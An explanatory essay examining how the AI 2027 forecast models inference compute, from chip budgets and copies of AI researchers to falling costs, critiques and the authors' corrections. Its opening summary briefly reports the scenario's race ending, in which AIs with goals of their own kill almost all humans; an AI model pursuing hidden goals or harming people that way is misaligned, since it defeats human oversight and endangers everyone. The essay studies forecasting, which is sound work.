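# How AI 2027 Treats Inference Compute in Its Takeoff Forecast

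## What does AI 2027 forecast, and where does inference compute enter?

AI 2027 is a scenario about the near future of AI that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over first the coding and then all of the research needed to build better AI. In March 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than any human. By December it has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues despite signs that its AIs have goals of their own, and those AIs kill almost all humans in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to a safer way of building AIs, and humans remain in control.

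Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project. Lifland, a forecaster, and Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, worked on it full-time. Dean, then a Harvard student, worked part-time. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

Five supplements give the reasoning behind the story, and three of them are relevant to inference. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects how many AI chips the world will have, who will use them and for what. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written with forecasters from the company FutureSearch, estimates when an AI will match the best human coders while working much faster and more cheaply. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence, a period it calls the takeoff.

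*AI 2027* places the superhuman coder in March 2027, earlier than most of its authors' own central estimates. Lifland's overall median in April 2025, after allowing for factors outside the models, was 2030. Jurkovic's was 2028 and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2033. According to the version of *AI 2027* posted on the forum LessWrong, the scenario authors' medians ran from 2028 to 2030, and the years they thought most likely were 2027 and 2028. The takeoff forecast therefore assumes the March 2027 date and estimates what would follow. The authors say a later superhuman coder would also mean a slower takeoff, since slow progress up to that point would be evidence that the remaining steps are hard too.

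### Training, inference and the units of measurement

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training sets those numbers, and inference uses the trained model to continue a text one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a model reads or writes, somewhat shorter than an English word on average. Every token takes some computing power, so a company needs more chips if it wants a model to reason for longer or do more work at once.

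A copy is one running stream of a model's work. Many copies can share one set of loaded weights, so running them together is much more efficient than running them separately, but each copy still needs memory for the text it is working on. AI 2027 expresses a copy's speed as a multiple of human thinking speed, which it puts at ten words per second. A copy at 30 times human speed therefore produces about 300 words per second.

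Dean measures computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing performance of one H100, the most widely used Nvidia chip in 2023 and 2024. Two newer chips may count as one H100-equivalent or as five, depending on their performance. The unit fits training best, but Dean also considers it a good proxy for inference. When counting AI copies, Dean instead uses memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from their memory.

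AI researchers need compute to run, and they also need compute for experiments to test their ideas. AI 2027 counts the two separately, and forecasts that in June 2027 OpenBrain will use 6% of its compute to run copies of the researchers and 25% for experiments. Serving customers and generating training data also involve running trained models, but they don't add to the research workforce.

### The four milestones

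Kokotajlo and Lifland use four milestones to divide the takeoff. For each one, the table lists a shortened definition, the date in the race version of the scenario, and the progress multiplier, which measures how much an AI at that level speeds up research.

| Milestone | What it requires | Scenario date | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the coding of the company's best engineer 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has human researchers, on 5% of its compute | March 2027 | 5 |
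| Superhuman AI researcher | Meets the same standard of speed and numbers for the whole job of the best AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Has the same speed and numbers, and surpasses the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the company's median researcher | November 2027 | 250 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpasses the best human professional at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the best and the median professional | December 2027 | 2,000 |

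"Twice the gap" means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher were worth three median researchers, a superintelligent AI researcher would be worth nine of the best.

The coding milestone covers implementing experiments but not choosing which ones to run. It requires the AI to finish tasks 30 times as fast as the top engineer, so a job that takes the engineer 30 hours must take the AI one hour, however fast it generates text. Time spent waiting for experiments does not count. One agent may use several copies of the AI at once, in the simplest case by making several attempts at a task and keeping the best.

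Inference first enters the forecast through these requirements. An AI that codes as well as the best engineer and 30 times as fast is not a superhuman coder if running the required number of agents takes 20% of the company's compute. An AI that codes equally well and stays within the compute limit, but works only at human speed, doesn't qualify either. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore treat compute use and speed as a separate hurdle, which an AI has to clear after it has acquired the skills. The 5% limit is roughly the share of compute they expect leading companies to be using for AI researchers when the milestone arrives.

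Under these definitions, if running a capable model took ten times as much compute as the authors think, the forecast would show a later date for the superhuman coder, rather than a smaller workforce or a weaker effect on research. The multiplier attached to the milestone would stay at 5. The milestone also depends on the company, because one with twice the chips could meet the 5% condition with a model that needs twice as much compute to run. A company cannot get closer to the target by dismissing people, because Kokotajlo and Lifland fix the number of human researchers at their 2025 projection.

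### What the progress multiplier measures

The progress multiplier is the number of weeks of research without AI help that would yield as much progress as one week with it. At a multiplier of 5, a company makes five weeks' worth of progress every week. The multiplier compares a company that uses AI freely with the same company using no AI newer than 2024 to speed up its algorithmic research, with no significant growth in compute in either case. It covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, so it is far smaller than the speedup in coding alone.

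The multiplier applies only to software, meaning better algorithms and data, which let a company get more capability out of the same chips. The authors attribute about half of past AI progress to software and half to more compute. So if compute keeps growing at its normal pace, a software multiplier of 4 makes overall progress about 2.5 times as fast, which the authors round to "roughly 2x".

The multiplier is also a relative speed, so a high multiplier does not guarantee that much is left to discover. AI 2027 gives the example of a multiplier of 100. If human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would hit the same limits after 18 to 37 days.

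### From chips to the length of the takeoff

The supplements together supply a chain of reasoning that runs from the world's chip factories to the date of superintelligence:

1. The world's stock of AI computing power grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027.
2. The leading company's share of that stock rises from between 5% and 10% to between 15% and 20%.
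3. In 2027 the company spends about 6% of its compute on running AIs that do its research.
4. That budget pays for hundreds of thousands of copies at tens of times human thinking speed. The company can have more copies if it accepts slower ones, and the reverse.
5. This workforce multiplies the speed of software progress.
6. The faster software progresses, the less calendar time passes between one milestone and the next.

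Finally, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next on a fixed supply of chips, then use the multiplier to shorten that time. For the step from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, they give a 15% chance that there is no gap, because the first superhuman coder may already be a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, they expect humans to need about four years. Their simulation gradually raises the multiplier from 5 to 25 over the step. An average speedup of about 11 would turn four years into a little over four months. The simulation's median, which includes the cases with no gap, is 0.3 years.

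The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence, over all the steps, is about a year. That puts superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the story, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

The connection between the fourth and fifth steps is weak. Dean calculates how many copies can run and at what speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier to each milestone based on surveys and their own judgement, rather than calculating it from Dean's figures. The two calculations are connected only through the milestone definitions, which require a workforce about as large as Dean's budget can support. Dean's table lists copies and multipliers for each quarter of 2027 but doesn't derive one from the other.

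The authors did not calculate the story from the supplements. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the compute forecast came early and went more or less directly into the scenario. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast influenced how far apart the milestones were, but otherwise these two forecasts served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

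### Why a software-driven takeoff still needs inference

Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow about fortyfold by the end of 2027, but this growth does not drive the takeoff in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast. They assume no increase in training compute after the superhuman coder arrives and ask how far software improvements alone could advance AI. They focus on software because its feedback loop is faster than that of hardware. A company can use an improved algorithm almost immediately to train a better AI, whereas an improved chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

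Inference therefore matters to the takeoff as labour. AI researchers running on chips do the work that human employees did before, and that work produces software that gets more out of the same hardware. Growth in the stock of chips helps explain why OpenBrain can run so many AI researchers by 2027. After that point, the forecast would be the same even if chip factories stopped delivering. The authors list as a limitation that their model omits growth in training and experiment compute. Including that growth would make the takeoff faster.

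### The AI workforce in the scenario

The superhuman coder in the scenario is a model called Agent-3. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it at 30 times human thinking speed, which AI 2027 equates with 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. The 50,000 figure is 30 times the number of researchers AI 2027 expects such a company to have, which implies a human staff of about 1,700. These totals imply four copies per coder, but a footnote puts the average at roughly eight, which would leave only 25,000 coders, half of what the milestone requires.

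Agent-3 uses more computing power on important or difficult tasks, through longer chains of reasoning, more planning, repeated attempts or additional copies. The figures for copies and coders are therefore averages over very different kinds of work.

With 30 times as many copies as human staff, each working 30 times as fast, the AIs supply about 900 times the staff's labour, before allowing for their greater skill. Yet algorithmic progress runs at only 4 times its normal rate, which AI 2027 attributes to bottlenecks and diminishing returns on coding labour. By June this progress multiplier has risen to 10, although the number of copies has grown by only a quarter, to 250,000. Most of the gain must therefore come from better AIs, faster ones or better use of them. In August the multiplier reaches 25.

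Agent-4, the superhuman AI researcher, appears in the September chapter. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each week is roughly a year for the AI workforce. Progress also runs at about 50 times its normal rate, and AI 2027 names a single constraint at this point, the shortage of compute for experiments. In the race ending, the copies of Agent-4 speed up to 60 times human speed. In November, they are replaced by 400,000 copies of Agent-5, which meets the definition of a superintelligent AI researcher. From March to November, the number of copies only doubles, while the multipliers that Kokotajlo and Lifland attach to the corresponding milestones rise from 5 to 250.

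## How do the authors get from a compute budget to hundreds of thousands of AI researchers?

Dean first projects how many chips the leading company will have and what share of them will run AI researchers, mostly by extrapolating past trends. Dean then works out how fast those chips can generate text and how many copies of the AI researcher can share that output, assuming a model and a chip that did not exist in April 2025.

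### The compute budget

Dean expects the world's stock of AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. Better chip designs contribute a factor of about 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. The limits on production are advanced packaging, which connects processors to their memory, and the manufacture of that memory. Dean does not expect the supply of silicon wafers to be a constraint before 2028, because in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the main manufacturer.

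The leading company's compute grows faster than the world's because its share of the total also rises. Using OpenAI as the example, Dean projects that this share will rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027, as investors pay for new datacenters and smaller buyers get crowded out. In the forecast, the company averages 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, 4 million in 2026, 7 million in the first quarter of 2027 and 15 million in the fourth quarter.

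The table shows how Dean divides this compute in 2024 and in the last quarter of 2027, in the race version of the scenario. The last two columns show Dean's shares multiplied by the company's total.

| Use | Share, 2024 | Share, late 2027 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents, late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 2,500 | 900,000 |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% | 10,000 | 5.3 million |
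| Generating synthetic training data | 20% | 22% | 50,000 | 3.3 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 100,000 | 3 million |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% | 83,000 | 2 million |
| Monitoring AIs | 2% | 4% | 5,000 | 600,000 |

Dean calls this division a best guess rather than an informed forecast. AI researchers get only 6% because the company would already have plenty of research labour, and running more copies would use chips that it needs more for experiments. Dean doesn't calculate the best split between the two. In late 2027 the company could double its AI workforce by cutting experiments from 35% of its compute to 29%, so the 6% figure depends heavily on how much a shortage of compute for experiments would hurt research.

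Inference as a whole takes much more than 6% of the company's compute. With synthetic data, customers and monitoring included, it takes as much as 45% in late 2027. The 4% given for monitoring doesn't follow from Dean's own assumptions. Dean assumes that a model using a tenth as much compute checks half of the text from customers' and researchers' AIs, so monitoring should take a twentieth of their combined share, or about 1% of compute in late 2027.

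### Why more copies means slower copies

When a model writes, its chips spend more time fetching numbers from memory than doing arithmetic. For every token, they must read the model's weights. They must also read the copy's stored context, a set of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing all the earlier text. Copies that run together can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own context. So, if arithmetic and communication between chips take no extra time:

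**time per token = (size of weights + number of copies × context per copy) ÷ memory bandwidth**

Running more copies of the model at once produces more text in total, because each reading of the weights serves more copies. It also slows each copy, because the chips have more context to read. A company that wants faster copies can run fewer of them, or divide the model among several chips that read their parts at the same time. As the model is divided among more chips, they eventually spend too long passing results to one another.

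Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a study of how much text the world's chips can generate, supports this account. It examines Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters (weights). When Kimi generates text, fetching data takes longer than arithmetic, no matter how many users share the chips. When it processes a prompt, it can handle all the tokens at once, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

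Dean's calculation for early 2027 uses these assumptions:

- **The model** has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes (TB) at 4 bits each. Dean starts from an estimated 200 billion for GPT-4o and multiplies by the square root of 1,000, because the new model uses about 1,000 times as much training compute as GPT-4. That gives 6.3 trillion, which Dean rounds up to 10 trillion.
- **Each copy** has an average context of 20,000 tokens, which takes up about 25 gigabytes (GB).
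- **The chip** is a hypothetical inference chip that the company designs itself. It has the processing power of 100 H100s and the memory bandwidth of 200, or 720 TB a second. It holds 17.8 TB and costs $600,000. (A footnote describes the memory as 360 stacks of 24 GB, which would be only 8.6 TB.)

Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 of these chips. To get as many copies as possible, the company puts a complete model on every chip and fills the remaining memory with the contexts of 440 copies. Each chip reads 16 TB per step, so the 440,000 copies run at 45 tokens a second each. To get fast copies, the company spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group of chips. That gives 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second each. These copies are 30 times as fast, but the chips generate only about a fifteenth as much text in total.

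The forecast falls between these extremes because it assumes the company will care about the number of copies and their speed roughly equally. In the first quarter of 2027, the company runs 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. That rises to 400,000 copies at 290 tokens a second in the second quarter, 500,000 at 360 in the third, and 600,000 at 430 in the fourth, when it uses 10,000 chips. Part of the later growth comes from smaller models that are just as capable.

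### The first quarter of 2027, step by step

Dean does not say how the company arranges its chips to reach 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. The following reconstruction gives the same result:

1. The company has 7 million H100-equivalents. Six percent of that is 420,000, which Dean rounds to 400,000, or 4,000 of the hypothetical chips.
2. Four chips hold one instance of the model, so the company runs 1,000 instances.
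3. Each instance serves 300 copies, which makes 300,000 in total.
4. At every step, an instance reads 5 TB of weights and 7.5 TB of context, or 12.5 TB.
5. Its four chips can read 2,880 TB a second, so they complete 230 steps a second. Each step adds one token to every copy's text.

Each step reads more context data than weights, so the result is sensitive to how much text each copy has to keep in its context. With contexts of 100,000 tokens, each step reads 42.5 TB and the speed falls to about 68 tokens a second. The company could keep the original speed by running only 60,000 copies.

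Dean's 20,000 tokens is close to the average that Epoch AI reports for AI coding agents in 2026, about 25,000 per request. But coding sessions can easily reach several hundred thousand tokens, and an AI that works on a research project for days may well need that much. Better compression could offset the longer contexts. Kimi K2.6 stores about 33 kilobytes per token of context, while Dean's model stores 1,250, a difference only partly explained by Dean's model being ten times as large.

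The speed also depends on numerical precision. Dean's quarterly table lists the model as 8-bit, but the calculation uses 4 bits. If the weights and the stored context both used 8 bits per value, the chips would have to read twice as much data, and the speed would halve to 115 tokens a second.

Real systems also fall well short of their rated bandwidth. Epoch AI compared its own model of inference with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. The model fit best when it assumed 30% of rated bandwidth, partly because of communication between chips, and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Dean's calculation assumes full bandwidth and no delay. Epoch AI's figures would reduce the 230 tokens a second in the reconstruction above to about 50. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, can roughly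 triple that to 150. A chip built for inference might also do better than the Nvidia chips in the tests.

### The limit on arithmetic

Dean's calculation of copies and speed leaves out the arithmetic that the chips also have to do. At 230 tokens a second, 300,000 copies write 69 million tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹³, so the copies need about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. The theoretical peak of 400,000 H100-equivalents is about 1.6 × 10²¹, if they can do 4-bit arithmetic at twice their 8-bit rate, as recent chips can. Epoch AI estimates that chips achieve about 65% of their peak in practice. At that rate, Dean's company would have about a quarter less computing power than it needs.

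This estimate includes only the text that the copies write, but AI researchers also have to read code, experimental results and one another's messages. Epoch AI's typical coding agent reads 25 tokens for every one it writes. Even if 80% of that input were cached from earlier steps, reading and writing together would take six times as much computation as writing alone.

A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token would need less arithmetic. Dean treats a model with 20 trillion parameters, 2.5 trillion of them active at a time, as equivalent to an ordinary model with 10 trillion. The larger model would need a quarter of the operations. But 300 copies together would use nearly all the parameters at each step, so the chips would have to read 10 TB of weights instead of 5 TB, and the speed would fall to about 165 tokens a second. At that speed, with the reading included, the arithmetic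 would require about 94% of the chips' theoretical peak, still well above the 65% they achieve in practice.

### Figures that do not match

The project's documents give several sizes for the AI workforce. The table below converts tokens to words at three-quarters of a word per token, and then to multiples of human thinking speed, taken as ten words a second. The last column multiplies the number of copies by their speed as a rough measure of total output.

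| Source and period | Copies | Speed relative to human thinking | Copies × speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, quarterly table, early 2027 | 300,000 | 17 | 5 million |
| AI 2027, March 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 6 million |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2027 | 200,000 | 30 | 6 million |
| Dean, quarterly table, third quarter of 2027 | 500,000 | 27 | 14 million |
| AI 2027, September 2027 | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million |
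| Dean, quarterly table, late 2027 | 600,000 | 32 | 19 million |
| Dean, summary, late 2027 | 1 million | 50 | 50 million |

Most of the differences come from trading the number of copies against their speed. The scenario has fewer, faster copies than Dean's table but about the same total output. By Dean's method, 200,000 copies at 400 tokens a second would be possible in the first quarter if each instance of the model ran on about nine chips instead of four. The summary of Dean's supplement is the exception, because it describes a workforce that produces more than two and a half times as much as the one in Dean's table, in the same period and with the same 6% of compute.

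Kokotajlo and Lifland start from slightly different inputs, 5% of 10 million H100-equivalents, and estimate about 400 tokens a second for each of the 200,000 copies. Like the scenario, they count these as 50,000 agents working 30 times as fast as the best humans. This assumes that an AI thinking 30 times as fast also finishes its work 30 times as fast. If it needed three times as many words as a human to solve the same problem, it would be only ten times as fast, unless it could divide the thinking among copies working in parallel.

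### How the projections compare with 2026

The forecast of total compute has been close so far. Dean projected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by then, of which roughly 16 million were in operation. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives 1.74 million at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That was more than four times the total a year earlier, and is consistent with Dean's average of 1 million for 2025.

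Dean projected that the leading company would average 4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. According to Epoch AI, outside forecasts of OpenAI's power capacity suggest that its compute will grow about fourfold again in 2026. OpenAI would then end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents and average just under 4 million over the year.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, more than Dean expected the leading company to spend. Dean's supplement puts the figure at $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another. The rental price of AI chips rose about 30% during 2026, which may explain part of the difference.

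AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the organisation's review of its own scenario, also found compute growth "mostly on pace", although progress across all the quantitative measures combined was about 65% of the predicted rate. The largest training run was a possible exception, because the authors thought that, as of early 2026, no leading company had used substantially more training compute than OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model depends on much larger training runs, so the models that companies use in 2027 may be smaller and cheaper to run.

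Dean's division of the budget fits the evidence less well. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve its products, according to Epoch AI, compared with 30% in Dean's projection. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Dean allocates only 4% of the budget to experiments that year and 40% to training. Epoch AI and Dean may define experiments and training differently. But if experiments already took a large share in 2024, the compute used for them would grow much less by 2027 than the 500-fold increase in Dean's figures.

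Cutting customers' share of compute may also be harder than Dean assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to generate text grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The company in Dean's forecast would have to turn away a great deal of business to reduce that share from 28% in 2026 to 13% in late 2027.

Commercial models in 2026 are much slower than Dean's AI researchers. In Epoch AI's spot checks, GPT-5.5 generated 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 40 to 45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50 to 60. These speeds are close to those in Dean's arrangement for running as many copies as possible, which companies have good reason to choose for ordinary customers. They could run models faster for their own research, at a higher cost per token.

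Total output is a better comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's latest chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could together generate 6 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6 with 25,000-token contexts. That is about 750 tokens a second per H100-equivalent. A model ten times as large might generate 75, but Dean's forecast for early 2027 requires about 170.

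The hypothetical chip accounts for much of that difference. An Nvidia GB200 rack, which combines 72 chips, has 576 TB a second of bandwidth and 13.4 TB of memory, not far below Dean's single chip. But the rack has the processing power of about 180 H100s, so it uses almost twice as much of the compute budget as Dean's chip does. If the company's 400,000 H100-equivalents consisted of these racks, it would have 44% of the bandwidth that Dean assumes.

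Dean's calculation puts the entire research workforce on the new chip from the first quarter of 2027. But Dean expects AI-assisted chip design to take off only during that year, and new designs are slow to reach mass production. OpenAI still relies predominantly on Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If the company used GB200 racks instead of the new chip, and Dean's other assumptions stayed the same, it could run about 130,000 copies, not 300,000, at 230 tokens a second.

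## How fast do they expect the cost of running a capable AI to fall?

AI 2027's supplements contain three forecasts of falling costs. Dean expects a dollar to buy more computing power each year and the company's best model to shrink during 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate how fast the price of a fixed level of ability will fall. That price already reflects cheaper chips, smaller models, software that runs models more efficiently, and models that need fewer tokens to solve a problem. Multiplying the three rates would therefore count some gains twice.

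### Cheaper chips and smaller models

Dean expects a dollar to buy about 1.4 times as much computation each year as the year before. He expects the full cost of owning one H100-equivalent to fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027. At that rate, a 30-fold improvement would take about ten years, so cheaper hardware can supply only a small part of the gains that the timelines forecast requires.

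Dean assumes a much larger gain for inference. An H100 costs about $11,000 for each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth. The Nvidia chip that Dean expects to be in wide use in 2027 would cost about $5,200 by the same measure, and the AI company's hypothetical inference chip about $830. Dean's calculation of the AI workforce relies on a thirteenfold improvement, compared with the twofold improvement in Nvidia's plans.

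The model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters in the first half of 2027 to 5 trillion in the third quarter and 2 trillion in the fourth. Dean expects much of this to come from distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. But over the same months the AI also advances from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. Dean attributes this to better algorithms found by automated research, so the smaller model is a result of the takeoff and not independent evidence for it.

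Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the company's stock of inference chips grows 2.5-fold and the total output of its AI copies grows 3.7-fold. Each chip therefore produces only 1.5 times as much text, even though the model shrinks to a fifth of its former size. This is probably because the chips still have to read every copy's context. If the weights shrink from 5 TB to 1 TB and each context stays at 25 GB, 240 copies sharing four chips would run at about 410 tokens a second, close to Dean's 430. Smaller models usually need less memory for each token of context, so Dean's figures for late 2027 may be too low.

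### The cost-and-speed gap

The cost of running an AI with a given ability matters most for forecasting when the superhuman coder will arrive. In their preferred method, Lifland and Jurkovic start from an AI that matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and add up the time needed to close each remaining gap. The cost-and-speed gap is the time from an AI that does the company's coding at a human engineer's cost and speed to one that meets the milestone's standard of 30 times as many agents, each 30 times as fast.

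Lifland's median estimate was 6.9 months, with an 80% interval from 1 to 48. Jurkovic's was 6 months, with an interval from 1 to 36. The FutureSearch forecasters' was 13.5 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 36. These are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The simulation crosses the gap in less calendar time because AI is already speeding up research by then.

Lifland's main evidence came from Epoch AI, which tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. For models released since January 2024, the median was 200-fold, but Epoch AI was unsure that the fastest declines would last. It left out reasoning models because they write long chains of thought before they answer, so their price per token understates the cost of an answer.

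Lifland thought the price of coding agents might fall even faster. Most of Epoch AI's benchmarks required short answers, which left little room to save money by using fewer tokens. The trends also started when AI already cost less than a human, and Lifland expected prices to fall fastest before that point, soon after AI first becomes able to do a task.

On RE-Bench, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the June version at about a tenth of the cost. A tenfold fall in four months equals a 1,000-fold fall in a year. Lifland discounted this figure because later data suggested the improvement between those two versions was unusually large. A superhuman coder would also waste less compute to begin with than the agents in that comparison, which made many attempts and kept the best.

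To convert a rate into a waiting time, Lifland asked how long a 30-fold fall in cost would take:

**years = log 30 ÷ log (yearly fall in price)**

If costs fall 10-fold a year, the required reduction takes about 1.5 years, and if they fall 10,000-fold a year, it takes a little over four months. Lifland took these as the plausible range, then widened it to between 0.1 and 4 years. The median of 6.9 months is the geometric mean of the wider range's two ends. It implies that costs fall about 360-fold a year, seven times Epoch AI's median rate.

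Jurkovic's examples suggested that costs fall about 10-fold a year. Jurkovic also guessed that the first sufficiently skilled systems would cost 10 to 100 times too much, so at that rate they would take one to two years to become cheap enough. The six-month median accounts for the possibility that developers never let costs get so high, in which case the first system might be cheap enough from the start.

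### Why cheaper does not mean faster

A lower price per token lets a company run more copies, but each copy still works through its task one step at a time. In Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4 on difficult science questions fell roughly 300-fold between GPT-4 and Phi 4, a small model. According to Lifland, speed rose only about 3.5-fold. Lifland expected coding agents to speed up more because they would learn to use fewer tokens. An agent that needs a tenth of the tokens finishes ten times as fast and costs a tenth as much.

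But Lifland's calculation had a different problem. The milestone requires 30 times as many agents, each working 30 times as fast, so the cost per task has to fall 900-fold for the same budget to cover them. A 30-fold fall would only offset the extra speed, leaving each agent's hourly cost unchanged. The FutureSearch forecasters had considered a 900-fold fall, which would take about three years at 10-fold a year, but rejected it as too conservative, partly because they expected the AI to be faster than humans already when it reached human cost.

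The authors acknowledged the mistake in December 2025, in a note added to the supplement. They said Lifland should have reasoned about speed and copies instead of speed and cost. The note combines the two into one measure, the equivalent increase in parallel labour. It counts a gain in speed as its square, so one worker who is twice as fast is worth four ordinary workers. The target is then:

**30 (copies) × 30 × 30 (speed, squared) = 27,000**

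The note applies this to both sets of evidence:

- **RE-Bench:** Using a tenth of the tokens makes each copy ten times as fast but doesn't allow more copies. Parallel labour grows 100-fold in four months, or a millionfold a year. Growing 27,000-fold takes 0.7 years.
- **Epoch AI's prices:** In nine months, the price per token falls 30-fold and speed doubles. Each copy now uses twice as many tokens a second, so the company can afford 15 times as many copies, not 30. Parallel labour grows 15 × 2 × 2 = 60-fold, and growing 27,000-fold takes 1.9 years.

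The original 6.9 months becomes about 9 or about 22 months, depending on the evidence. The squared term is an assumption, but it doesn't change the result much. If a gain in speed were worth only as much as an equal gain in copies, the estimates would be about 12 and 18 months.

### Titotal's critique

In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the timelines forecast. Titotal mainly criticized the assumption that the length of the tasks AIs can do might grow faster than exponentially, but some of the criticisms also apply to the cost-and-speed gap. Titotal didn't examine the number of copies or the takeoff forecast.

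Titotal objected that the gap estimates are guesses about a technology that does not exist yet, so there is no good way to validate them. The cost and speed gap is the largest that Lifland and Jurkovic estimated directly. In Lifland's version, it accounts for 6.9 of 24.5 months, excluding the task-length gap, which they simulated.

Titotal also examined how the simulation converts those months into calendar time. AI research speeds up only the software half of progress, while compute contributes at a constant rate, apart from a slowdown after 2029. With a progress multiplier of 5, overall progress is three times as fast, so a 6.9-month gap takes 2.3 months.

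To test the assumed speedup, titotal ran the formula backwards from 2025, which implied that AI progress had become 66% faster since 2022. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some mistakes and unclear explanations, and awarded a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They would have liked more empirical validation, but did not think it feasible for a model that included every important factor. They had not studied the objection about research speedups in depth, but thought the speedups looked reasonable. Lifland conceded that the number of parameters set by judgement was a reason to distrust the forecast.

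In their December 2025 notes, the authors acknowledged a bug in the speedup formula. They had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave 3.06 instead of 1.87. By Lifland and Jurkovic's account, the bug made the median date of the superhuman coder about nine months too early. The intended formula would also have avoided most of the problem that titotal found, because when run backwards it approaches 1 and never falls below it.

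### More inference per task

The price of an existing ability can fall while the newest abilities get more expensive. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of the cost of running models on benchmarks, found that much of the improvement in scores came from models that cost more to run. If a new model uses ten times as many tokens per task, the same chips complete a tenth as many tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the burden of inference costs will persist. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument and responds to it. In Ord's view, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs. A company pays for training once but pays for those longer outputs on every task.

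Ord estimated how much more reinforcement learning it takes to match a given increase in inference, using two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching a 100-fold increase in inference would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI considers this evidence thin because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. It adds that better training methods can greatly improve the return on reinforcement learning.

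A reader raised Ord's argument with the authors after they published their revised forecast, the AI Futures Model. The reader suggested that an AI might be able to automate coding in 2031 but remain too expensive to deploy until 2035. Lifland replied that the milestone includes efficiency, so the forecast date would be 2035, and that the 2031 system would only be a very expensive way of getting the same abilities.

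Lifland also doubted that extra inference explained most recent progress. The revised model treats the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as equivalent to a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. On Lifland's reading of Ord's rates, GPT-4 would need 100 times as much inference to match GPT-5 if the gains came from reinforcement learning, and a million times as much if they came from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

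On tests by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, GPT-4o levels off at tasks that take humans about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses. GPT-5 reaches tasks of more than two hours, and no practical amount of inference would let GPT-4o do the harder ones. This is a strong objection to using a single exchange rate, but a company also needs to know how many tokens GPT-5 uses on a two-hour task, because that determines how many agents the company can run.

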